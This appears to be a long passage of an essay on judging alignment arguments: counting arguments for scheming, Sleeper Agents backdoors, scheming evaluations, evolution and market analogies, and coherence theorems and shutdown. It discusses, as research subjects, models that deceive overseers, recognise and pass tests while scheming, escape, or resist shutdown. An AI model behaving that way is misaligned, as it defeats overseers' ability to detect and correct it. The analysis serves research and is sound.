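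Belrose then named a candidate, the neural-network Gaussian process, which describes mathematically the functions that very wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to get from such low-level properties to anything about deception. Belrose told him to make such an argument, since she had never seen it done. Hubinger agreed that somebody should work through the arguments carefully in public, but said he was too busy with experiments.

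Greenblatt made the most concrete suggestion about what to count inside a network. A network trained on long tasks probably computes many predictions about the distant future, but it needs to compute something that tracks reward almost perfectly only once. If training attached the network's motivation to one of its internal quantities at random, a long-range goal would be the likelier result. He listed the argument's assumptions himself, including that the model has a goal slot and reasons explicitly about getting high reward. Finding out whether training attaches motivation in anything like this way would require studying networks.

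### What a week of comments could settle

Belrose and Pope posted on 27 February 2024. Turner's own critique, published on 5 March, gave the corrected diagnosis that the arguments "are counting the wrong things". He also reported that Hubinger agreed the arguments are invalid if they count functions. This correction took at most seven days and required no experiments beyond those in Belrose and Pope's post. Their parallel argument had already shown that the inference fails, and Hubinger's exercise helped explain why.

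The commenters were already involved in the dispute. Hubinger's talk was one of the arguments at issue, Carlsmith had written the report, and Turner and Greenblatt had both seen drafts. The thread repeated a point about parameterizations that was in a draft but not in the published post. Greenblatt had also commented on the draft that Hubinger was not counting functions, but Belrose said she never saw those comments. She still thought that functions were the natural reading and that counts over parameters or programs were weaker arguments. Commenters therefore raised the objection that the post had left out the better version of the argument, but the post was not corrected.

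Carlsmith thought that the hazy argument survived. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Without knowing Bob's tastes, one should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob played golf last week. This hardly changes the guess about dinner, because it is a fact about his leisure. Similarly, learning that SGD avoids overfitting need not show that it avoids schemers. One would need to know which preference of SGD explains why it avoids overfitting, and whether that preference also counts against scheming.

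Carlsmith suggested that the preference might be for simplicity, which could favour schemers if their goals are simpler. Belrose and Pope had tried to rebut this with another parallel, in which an overfitting network counts as simple because it can output a constant outside the training set. Carlsmith doubted that fitting the data and then switching to a different function was simple. A program that did this for addition would need the rule for adding and a way to tell which problems were in the training set, while a program that always adds needs only the rule.

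The critics' own conclusion had a gap too. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but after one argument for scheming is refuted, its probability still depends on the remaining evidence. They spent only a few lines on evidence that scheming is unlikely. They argued that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also argued that deep networks favour functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. They promised to discuss this evidence in a later post, and Carlsmith said it interested him more than the philosophy of indifference. When Turner also claimed that the probability falls sharply without the counting argument, commenters asked why it had been low to begin with. Greenblatt agreed that enlarging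 networks and training them in the usual way of the time would probably not produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%.

People continued to use both arguments after the thread. In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* raised the indifference objection again, with the example of random chords of a circle, whose typical length depends on how they are chosen. Its author accepted that ignorance is a reason for uncertainty about an AI's goals, but not for confidence in doom. One reply was that the possibilities can be divided up in many ways, and almost none of these give a large share to minds that value human happiness. Another participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection.

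### What evidence from trained models adds

Belrose and Pope said that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalizing as people want, or it would not be economically useful. A commenter answered that developers have learned to predict the bias and work around it. When a model generalizes badly, they guess what was missing from the data, collect more and train again. Their eventual success shows that people can often correct a network when they can see its mistakes, but it gives little reassurance about mistakes that the network hides.

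A participant in a later discussion brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that supports parts of both positions. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to go right instead. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless strange rules would have fitted those episodes too, so the agent's success is evidence against predicting what an agent will learn just by counting the rules that fit its training. But the experimenters could move the coin because they knew which two goals to tell apart.

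Hubinger pointed to Sleeper Agents, a study in which his team deliberately gave language models hidden bad behaviour. Safety training then removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. He first wrote that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Turner replied that the researchers had put the deception there themselves, and Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, while still calling the results the strongest evidence available. The results are evidence about whether deception lasts once it exists, but the counting argument is about how often it appears.

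Scheming evaluations, which researchers ran on newer models in 2025 and 2026, place a finished model in a situation where deceiving its overseers would serve some goal and record how often it deceives them. The evaluations replace a guess about all possible models with a measured frequency for one. If the experimenters supplied the goal in their instructions, the result shows that the model can scheme and sometimes will, but it is little evidence of which goals training instils. If the model acts on a goal that nobody gave it, the result bears much more directly on the counting argument, although a few models from a few companies are a small sample.

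Passing an evaluation can also be weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being a schemer, honest models always pass, and schemers pass 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is a schemer to about 0.5%. If schemers usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.5%.

Developers have also changed how they train models since 2024. Turner limited his claim to networks trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted using human ratings. He accepted that very long training on task outcomes might well produce agents with broad goals. Carlsmith's estimate was always about models trained on varied, long tasks. A low rate of scheming in a chatbot from early 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the models that most concerned Carlsmith, and an evaluation of a 2026 model trained on long tasks tests his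 claim more directly than Turner's.

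## Checking analogies

Many arguments about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so they rely on analogies to cases that people already understand. A reader can test such an analogy by writing down its exact conclusion, identifying which features of the familiar case produced the result, and checking whether the new case has each of them.

In the invented post that compares a deceitful model to a thieving dog, the owner succeeds because he catches most thefts and the dog can't work out what he hopes to see and fake it. The laboratory may catch few of a capable model's lies, and the model may know exactly what its trainers are looking for. If so, the dog's good behaviour is no reason to expect good behaviour from the model, although the laboratory might still succeed for other reasons.

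The features that two cases must share for an analogy to hold depend on the conclusion. One case is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it is likely takes a shared mechanism. Checking the analogy also requires knowing why the familiar case turned out as it did. Readers can't learn this by rereading a post, and the participants in a long dispute about human evolution could not agree on it.

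### Human evolution as a model of AI training

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many domains while the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working. His analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on genes through their own and their relatives' offspring, and hunger and desire were enough to achieve this. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023, quotes Soares's point that when people became able to reason about fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, but instead invented condoms.

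Defenders of the analogy do not need AI training to copy evolution in detail. One argued that Soares's prediction concerns any AI at about human level or above, because such a system can reflect, deceive and have ideas nobody has had before, however it acquired those abilities. Another argued that selecting on results picks among many motives that look alike in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. He thought most of these motives would turn out badly, with evolution as one example. The claim that most would turn out badly is a counting argument, so it needs the same care as the counting argument that wrongly predicts overfitting.

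In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the critique of counting arguments, attributed the human jump to culture, which preserves some of what individuals learn, whereas in other animals all of it is lost at death. He assumed that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. On those assumptions, if human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of this learning, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

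Pope then listed what an AI developer would have to do to produce a jump in the same way. The table shows his list beside commenters' replies.

| Feature of human evolution | Pope on AI development | Reply in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's own learning signals make no mention of genetic fitness | Developers would have to build such a learner on purpose | Selecting behaviour directly could instil the wrong motives too |
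| The brain does about a billion times more learning than natural selection does | Nobody trains AI this way, because it wastes computing power | A better algorithm could cause a jump without that ratio |
| Natural selection never steps in to correct one person's learning | Developers can step in whenever they like | A fast learner could outrun the corrections or resist them |

He concluded that if we understand the mechanism and AI development lacks it, evolution should not serve even as an illustration. By comparison, he argued, if a company's cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars. One critic answered in a separate post that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent.

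A commenter called Jan objected that Pope was wrong to say only genes carry information between generations, since many animals also pass on what they learn, for example when the young copy their parents. Jan added that if having a way to pass on learning were enough to set off an explosion, other species would have built civilizations. Pope replied that those channels are full and give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture lets the total knowledge keep growing.

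A toy model shows that Pope's distinction makes sense. Suppose each generation learns one unit of useful knowledge and keeps a fraction *r* of what its parents had. The total settles at 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 units if *r* is 0.5 and 100 units if *r* is 0.99. If *r* reaches 1, the total grows by one unit every generation. Animals can therefore teach their young for millions of years without a takeoff, as long as *r* stays below 1.

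But in the same model, a tiny change in *r* separates a species that stagnates from one that takes off. Jan made a similar point about viruses, which cause an epidemic once each case leads to slightly more than one other. Pope's argument rules out a jump caused by a huge store of wasted learning in AI development, but not one caused by crossing some other threshold. Another commenter suggested one: the point when an AI understands enough to judge which of the texts it has read are worth learning from.

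Jan's deeper objection was that nobody knows what set humans apart. The candidates include culture, competition that rewarded people for modelling each other's minds, and selection for tameness. Pope's rule applies only if we understand the mechanism, and Jan thought we don't. Jan added that this did not make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn either.

The thread also led Pope to narrow his claim. One commenter argued that the world as a whole could meet Pope's conditions even if no sane developer would. Pope answered that nobody would suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than every earlier developer. The commenter called this a strawman because he had also named other routes, including better algorithms. Pope replied that his post argued mainly that evolution is no evidence for a jump, and that jumps from other sources were more likely. His post had already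 named two of these, AIs that do AI research and AIs that seek out their own training data.

The result of a feature test can also change when the new case changes. A later commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether models that reason at great length before answering now nearly meet Pope's conditions. A reply pointed out that developers can train on the content of that reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot act on what an animal saw or thought. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next, while each new brain starts afresh.

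### The same analogy with the opposite conclusion

Cannell (2023) accepted the comparison with evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and argued that it is reassuring. He scored evolution by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans do more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. He also wrote that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, archaeologists should find the ruins of extinct civilizations built by other animals. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence because intelligent species may simply be rare, as a participant observed.

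The main objection was that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not they become more numerous. Suppose 500 of 1,000 animals carry a gene that helps its carriers but harms the species, and each animal inherits its genes from a single parent. If carriers leave 0.99 offspring on average and the others 0.81, the next generation has 495 carriers and 405 others. The gene's share has risen from 50% to 55%, although there are fewer copies of it. People who could have more children and choose not to are failing by this standard, however many humans there are.

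Cannell replied that selection between groups would eventually act against a gene this harmful. He also thought the choice of measure didn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one. The critic was right about what selection within a species promotes, but whether that damages Cannell's conclusion depends on what "success" means. Another participant helped by separating four claims about a system trained with reward X.

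| Claim | What human evolution shows |
|---|---|
| The system will not necessarily want X | Humans are an example, since most people do not try to maximize their genetic fitness |
| The system cannot possibly want X | False, since somebody somewhere probably does |
| Without special precautions, the system will probably fail to achieve X at all | Little, unless its training resembles evolution |
| A system that wants something close to X will still bring about a lot of X | True so far, but it could fail if people replaced DNA with something else |

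Cannell disputed the first row, citing ancient people who lived for the success of their descendants. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* made the related point that genes can spread very well without their carriers caring about them.

Cannell agreed with one critic after the thread showed that they had been arguing partly about what "success" meant. The critic guessed that the future would hold about 1% as many gene copies as it could, and called that a failure. Cannell counted anything well above zero as success, because the arguments he was answering predict extinction.

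Cannell also changed his text. Two commenters quoted it as saying that the utility function "is fitness: gene replication count". It now says "something like fitness", with the gene count as an example, and describes humans as successful "by any reasonable measure" instead of "by this measure". Cannell does not mark the change in the post, and in a footnote he still calls arguments about the definition irrelevant. The new wording is harder to attack, but he does not accept the critics' objection in the post.

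### Markets as a model of intelligence

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, examined a different familiar case, markets. Theorists often model a capable AI as an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. In *Why Subagents?* he argued that markets, a standard example of efficiency, do not in general have a utility function. No series of trades can drain an efficient market of money, but the trades it will accept depend on who owns what.

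Suppose a mushroom costs three peppers. At that price, Alice, who prefers peppers, holds six for every mushroom, while Bob, who prefers mushrooms, holds one and a half peppers for each. If Alice owns nearly everything, including 20,000 mushrooms, the market will sell 10,000 of them for 60,000 peppers. If Bob owns nearly everything, with the same 20,000 mushrooms, the trade won't happen, because he wants more than 90,000 peppers. The utilities come from an example by Soares. His published version differentiates the logarithms incorrectly, which swaps Alice's and Bob's ratios of peppers to mushrooms, but his point that the market's choices depend on who owns the goods still holds after the correction.

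Soares replied that the market could still have consistent preferences about who gets what. Wentworth's case then depended on a more precise problem, which Soares stated in dollar terms.

| Offer | Alice | Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | −$1 | +$3 | Alice refuses |
| Bob pays | +$3 | −$1 | Bob refuses |
| Both offers together | +$2 | +$2 | The market has passed up $2 for each of them |

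An agent with a utility function that valued both people's money would have taken the $4. Wentworth thought that real systems have a strong reason to avoid being drained of money but no comparable reason to take every sure gain. Markets avoid being drained but don't take every sure gain, so on his view they would be the better model of intelligence.

Soares answered that Alice and Bob would find a way to get the money if they were clever enough and wanted it. When Alice has to pay, Bob can give her $2 of his $3, which leaves each $1 better off. If they cannot pay each other but know that the two offers are equally likely, they can agree in advance to accept whichever one they get, and each gains $1 on average. He thought good enough reasoners would do this without signing anything. They would still need a shared idea of a fair split, which their utility functions alone do not provide.

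By the feature test, a group passes up sure gains only if its members cannot make side deals. Wentworth's example of the pancreas and the thalamus has this feature, since the two will never bargain over the body's energy supply. Soares agreed, and said it was no coincidence that people fear AI and not pancreases. The analogy therefore holds for many existing systems but fails for the highly capable AI that alignment researchers worry about.

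Wentworth partly accepted this. Soares wrote that Wentworth seemed to change his mind on the spot, and Wentworth said Soares's account did not importantly misrepresent his views. He still thought a market was a better model of most humans than an agent was. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post he wrote with a co-author, makes the opposite case, that traders who are missing out on gains have reason to make contracts that capture them. The post does not claim to be fully rigorous and invites others to improve the argument. It also bears on whether a capable agent can have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

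### Who changed their minds

The objection that moved Wentworth came from Soares, who made it in conversation the morning after a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He needed several attempts because his abstract explanations had not worked. Soares published the objection more than a year later, in separate posts, so someone who read only *Why Subagents?* and its comments would not find his version.

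The evolution threads mostly produced more positions. In replying to Jan, Pope accepted that animals learn but denied that this mattered, and the false sentence in Pope's text of 11 April 2023 was still there in August 2026. The funder Open Philanthropy gave the essay a first prize in a contest, which prompted a critic to publish the biological objection again as a separate post. In another exchange Pope wrote that "Evolution analogies are bad". Cannell's main critic left the discussion, accusing him of arguing against a strawman, and Cannell accused the critic of refusing to agree on basics.

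The comments were still useful to readers. One commenter said that Pope's post had led them to stop using the standard evolution analogies, and the four claims about reward X show more clearly than Cannell's post what evolution can and cannot support. But neither Pope nor Cannell saw in any of this a reason to withdraw his conclusion. A long review of the arguments over the sharp left turn appeared as late as January 2025.

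The market claim was easier to correct because it implied a definite answer in a case with two people and four sums of money. Nobody has a comparably small example that shows how closely AI training must resemble evolution for one to be evidence about the other. Soares thought that much of the hard work in judging an abstract claim was working on it repeatedly until he had an example as small as the one with Alice and Bob, and he had not seen anybody else do that with Wentworth's claims.

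## Checking terms and theorems that everyone cites

Wentworth's point that nobody can drain an efficient market of money, although the market has no utility function, seems to conflict with what many alignment researchers believed was a theorem. For about fifteen years, papers and posts on AI risk had referred to "coherence theorems", which supposedly showed that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to throw away things it values. An agent that maximizes expected utility weights its utility for each outcome by that outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total.

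In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the coherence theorems cited in alignment arguments do not exist. He wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and found the error by looking up the theorems people cited.

People used the term "coherence theorem" for years without defining it or agreeing on which theorems it covered. To check such a term, a reader has to work out what it would have to mean for the arguments that use it to succeed, then search other people's books and papers for something that fits, because the post itself doesn't contain the evidence.

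### The claim and its history

Thornley set out the argument in three steps:

1. Theorems show that any agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who use the argument usually add that expected utility maximizers will tend to gather resources and resist being shut down. The theorems therefore seemed to give part of the case for AI risk a mathematical basis.

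The earliest source Thornley identified was Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro said he had derived the standard theorem about expected utility "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", and he made a similar claim in *The Basic AI Drives*. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* described a large family of theorems, which he compared to spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. Thornley's appendix quotes 14 works, including reference pages, a talk and several forum posts. He wrote that "the error seems to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade".

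### What the cited theorems establish

The best-known of the theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which are prospects that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences match the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other.
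- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance *p* of Y, when Z fills the remaining probability in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it strictly prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

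The table summarizes Thornley's account of this theorem and the others that people cite.

| Result | Content | Why it does not support step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Dominated strategies play no part in it |
| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Dominated strategies play no part in it |
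| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of the same kind | Dominated strategies play no part in it |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can inflict a sure loss on an agent if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them in the wrong way | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It does not concern preferences |
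| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting step 1, because it connects domination with expected utility. But it applies only to agents that already satisfy Completeness, and agents that violate Completeness cannot be expected utility maximizers. So step 1 needs a separate reason to think that violating Completeness leads to dominated strategies.

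Omohundro had not supplied a coherence theorem. Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked Completeness, and so had mistaken the absence of cycles for transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C has preferences that contain no cycle but aren't transitive.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness seems too obvious to need a reason, since an agent that must choose between two things will choose one. A person who keeps choosing X seems to prefer it, and one who picks at random seems indifferent. Thornley replied that there are two ways to lack a strict preference, and that slightly improving one of the options distinguishes them.

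Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which someone does not like either of two options at least as much as the other. A gap is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will strictly prefer either pot if an eleventh bill is added to it. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave her without one. If so, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

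### The money pump and a way around it

Money-pump arguments are the usual defense of the axioms. They are meant to show that a trader could exploit an agent that breaks an axiom, even if the agent knows every offer in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the money pump for Completeness in 1997. It uses an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and a third option B that the agent cannot compare with either.

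Suppose A is ten apples, A− is nine apples and B is a basket of bananas. The agent starts with ten apples, and a trader offers to swap them for the bananas. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers nine apples for the bananas, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. It would then have one apple fewer than it started with.

The agent's preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposed that it follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent may still swap its ten apples for the bananas, but then it will refuse the nine apples because it has turned down ten.

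He also argued that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it preferred A to B and B to C, because it would have to reject B and choose C. But by transitivity, the agent would also prefer A to C. It would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

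In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth had suggested another rule: trade only for something strictly better than what one already holds. Thornley pointed out that this rule fails if the trader offers the bananas and then eleven apples for them, because the agent refuses the bananas and keeps ten apples when it could have had eleven. As worded, Thornley's own rule allows the same mistake, since an agent that keeps its ten apples at the first step has not previously turned down anything better. To be safe in both cases, the agent must compare whole sequences of trades in advance, exclude any that end worse than another, and keep to one of the rest.

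A commenter found a different flaw. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and the agent loses the toss. If it is then offered $9, the rule requires it to refuse, because it likes $9 less than the $10 it turned down. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

### Yudkowsky's attempt to complete the theorem

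The thread grew to about 130 comments, and Yudkowsky wrote one of the most direct replies. The complete class theorem assumes transitivity and completeness, so he offered a money pump against agents that violate each one. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade and end up where it started, three pennies poorer. If an agent cannot compare two goods, he argued, a trader can swap one for the other in whichever direction helps complete a pump. Yudkowsky concluded that these arguments and the complete class theorem together amounted to at least one coherence theorem, and that the paper's title was therefore false.

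Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cycles, and that the swaps fail against an agent that follows his rule. Other commenters made some progress in repairing the argument about transitivity. One showed that a trader can exploit an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is *indifferent* between A and C. The agent pays a dollar to go from C to B and another to go from B to A, then accepts a dollar to go back to C, for a net loss of a dollar. Thornley conceded this case but said it did not cover an agent with a preferential gap between A and C.

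Another commenter then constructed a money pump for the gap. The agent picks C over A, since it has no preference between them, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it ends with A and two pence less. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about these trades would see that picking C leads to A minus two pence, and would take A at the start. But he also said he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced AI systems will know their trades in advance. The pump works without that assumption, so he conceded that there might be reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences.

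Yudkowsky thought Thornley was avoiding the question. He said that what mattered was domination, not whether a utility function represents the agent. He argued that nobody can exploit a rock because it has no preferences, but that this hardly disproves coherence theorems. Thornley answered that one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. Thornley had given only the preferences of a supposedly incoherent but undominated agent, so Yudkowsky asked him to describe what the agent would do in a couple of situations.

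The apple trader's agent can supply the behaviour. Suppose that when it faces a single choice, with no earlier offers, it acts as follows:

| Choice | The agent takes |
|---|---|
| Ten apples or the bananas | The bananas |
| The bananas or nine apples | Nine apples |
| Ten apples or nine apples | Ten apples |

No utility function can represent the agent's preferences over these three outcomes, because it would have to score the bananas at least as high as ten apples, nine apples at least as high as the bananas, and ten apples strictly higher than nine. Yet if the agent starts with ten apples and receives the offers in sequence, it accepts the bananas and refuses the nine apples, so the trader gains nothing.

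A defender can reply that the agent's outcomes should include its history, so that "nine apples after giving up ten" differs from "nine apples". One commenter who liked the post said that this might make the agent a utility maximizer after all, with a very strange utility function. Thornley answered a similar point by saying that coherence arguments have to specify what the agent has preferences about. A customer who keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about the sequence of swaps. If histories count, a utility function can fit almost any behaviour, so we can predict little about what an AI will do from knowing that it has one.

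One reply in the exchange was that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money, even if nobody pumps money out of it. Two participants asked how this applied to the agent in the post, and nobody had answered by June 2024. Someone who cannot compare an apple with a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

### Whether the dispute was only about a word

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems* both there and on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the others were plainly theorems about a kind of coherence. By the same reasoning, he said, somebody could write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that noted that Arrow's theorem has assumptions and accused everyone who had mentioned such theorems of an error. He also doubted that the writers in the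 appendix had ever believed that any advanced AI *must* maximize expected utility.

Thornley replied that he was disputing a weaker claim, namely that every agent that does not maximize expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He said people could use "coherence theorem" for any rough category they liked, but that step 1 is false on the meaning the argument needs and does not support the conclusion on a broader one.

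On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rohin Shah accepted most of the facts but disputed their importance. He and Thornley agreed on the theorem that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility if it has complete, transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies. Shah thought an English description of a theorem need not list every condition, so it was unfair to accuse people of an error for leaving some out.

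This defence would work if Completeness were a harmless technicality. Habryka considered Completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. A participant linked two older comments, and Habryka found he had strongly upvoted both. Another commenter suggested three more examples: a system that can't practically work out preferences over every possible trade, one that copies incomplete human values, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. The last is a deliberate safety measure, so a designer might want incomplete preferences.

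Habryka's objection to the title was therefore reasonable, because several readers expected the paper to deny that well-known theorems exist. But the omitted condition is the disputed one, and a reader who did not know of it could not judge whether the theorem applied to AI.

Some critics defended the conclusion without relying on the theorem. One argued that expected utility maximizers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, will probably get something close to one. Thornley thought this could well be right. He was disputing a different claim, that an agent that doesn't start out as a maximizer will probably become one to avoid being exploited.

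### Gustafsson's defence of the money pump

The most directly relevant objection to Thornley's rule came from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues for each of the four axioms. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has. In the apple example, an agent that holds bananas can no longer get ten apples, so it has no reason to refuse nine. Gustafsson infers that the irrational step must come earlier, when the agent gives up ten apples for a situation in which it may end up with nine. He uses this to construct a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose.

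An agent can also escape this pump by remembering what it has turned down and letting that affect its choices. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson said this was not a new idea but a form of "resolute choice", which his book had already criticized. He also pointed out that avoiding money pumps cannot be the only reason for Thornley's rule, because an agent with complete preferences could avoid them equally well.

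Thornley had anticipated part of this in a footnote. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas an argument about AI has to predict what a system will do. A trained system with a memory might let past options affect its choices even if that is irrational. Gustafsson replied that he did not see why his assumption would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

His point about the two ways to avoid money pumps limits what either side can conclude. If complete preferences and a rule about past options protect an agent equally well, the threat of exploitation cannot be used to predict which one an AI will have. That depends on how developers train the system.

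A commenter also questioned the principle behind the stronger pump. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas, and choosing the apple carries a tiny risk of ending up with a slightly worse banana. Gustafsson's principle tells her to take the good banana now. But that risk would settle the choice only if the two fruits were tied, and they aren't tied if she can't compare them.

### Formal work on incomplete preferences since 2023

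Thornley was interested in preferential gaps partly because he wanted to use them to design an agent that lets people switch it off, as he proposed in a February 2024 post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. If an agent has a preferential gap between running and being off, adding a small benefit to running does not make it prefer running, so it has less reason to resist shutdown.

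In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems meant to show that this is false. They concern agents that follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which excludes plans that end worse than another plan available at the start. This fixes the flaw that the offer of eleven apples exposes in Thornley's informal rule. Petersen's proofs could contain errors, but a reader can check them line by line, which nobody could do with "coherence theorems" in general.

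The safety proposal also works only if the gaps in the agent's preferences last. A commenter asked Thornley whether his agent would satisfy Completeness whenever it faced a decision for the second time. He answered that after choosing A over B, an agent must act as if it prefers A to a worse version of B, but need not act as if it prefers A to a better one. But after a wide enough variety of choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete. Researchers call this narrowing "trammelling". A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen had redefined the term, and that his rule made all the trammelling happen at the first step. If so, the theorems would still show that the agent avoids dominated strategies, but not that it remains willing to be shut down.

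Participants in Thornley's thread also worked on a replacement for the missing theorem. One guessed that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before each game and then stuck to it. Thornley said this roughly matched a published theorem. Nau had already shown a related result in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006). When Completeness is removed from a standard set of axioms, the agent's preferences are represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one.

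Gustafsson's later paper with Francis, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), examines cases in which someone with incomplete preferences has to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the Fabergé egg and which the wedding album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar, so it seems clearly better. But whichever way the coin landed, the choice is between the egg and the album, and the extra dollar does not make either one preferable to the other.

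Francis and Gustafsson argue that rationality requires a preference for the left box. Under a rival principle, a person need not prefer it, because she is certain not to like the right box's contents less than the left's. Taking the right box is therefore dominated if the boxes are compared by chances, but not if they are compared by outcomes. So "dominated", which both sides used to state step 1, also needs a definition before anyone can say whether an agent with preferential gaps avoids dominated strategies under uncertainty.

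### Why nobody corrected the claim sooner

Several people had discussed Completeness before Thornley, some of them before anyone made the claim about AI.

| Year | Author | Treatment of Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Robert Aumann | Published a utility theory that did without it |
| 2006 | Nau | Showed what takes the place of a single utility function without it |
| 2007 | Omohundro | Overlooked it in deriving expected utility |
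| 2018 | Shah | Argued that coherence arguments do not show that an agent must have preferences, without naming the axiom |
| 2019 | Wentworth | Gave a rule that protects an agent without it from a simple money pump |
| 2022 | Gustafsson | Defended it with a money pump |
| 2023 | Thornley | Pointed out that the cited theorems do not show that an agent without it is exploitable |

The lag before someone raised the error depends on what counts as raising it. Shah told Thornley that people had already made his criticism, and cited his own post. Thornley granted that one could have combined Shah's and Wentworth's arguments to show that no such theorem existed, but he had not seen anyone do so. By his account, the lag was about 16 years from Omohundro's paper, but it was about 12 if Wentworth's post counts. Habryka, Shah and Yudkowsky did not accept that the writers in the appendix had made the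 kind of error Thornley alleged, although Shah agreed with him about what the theorems establish.

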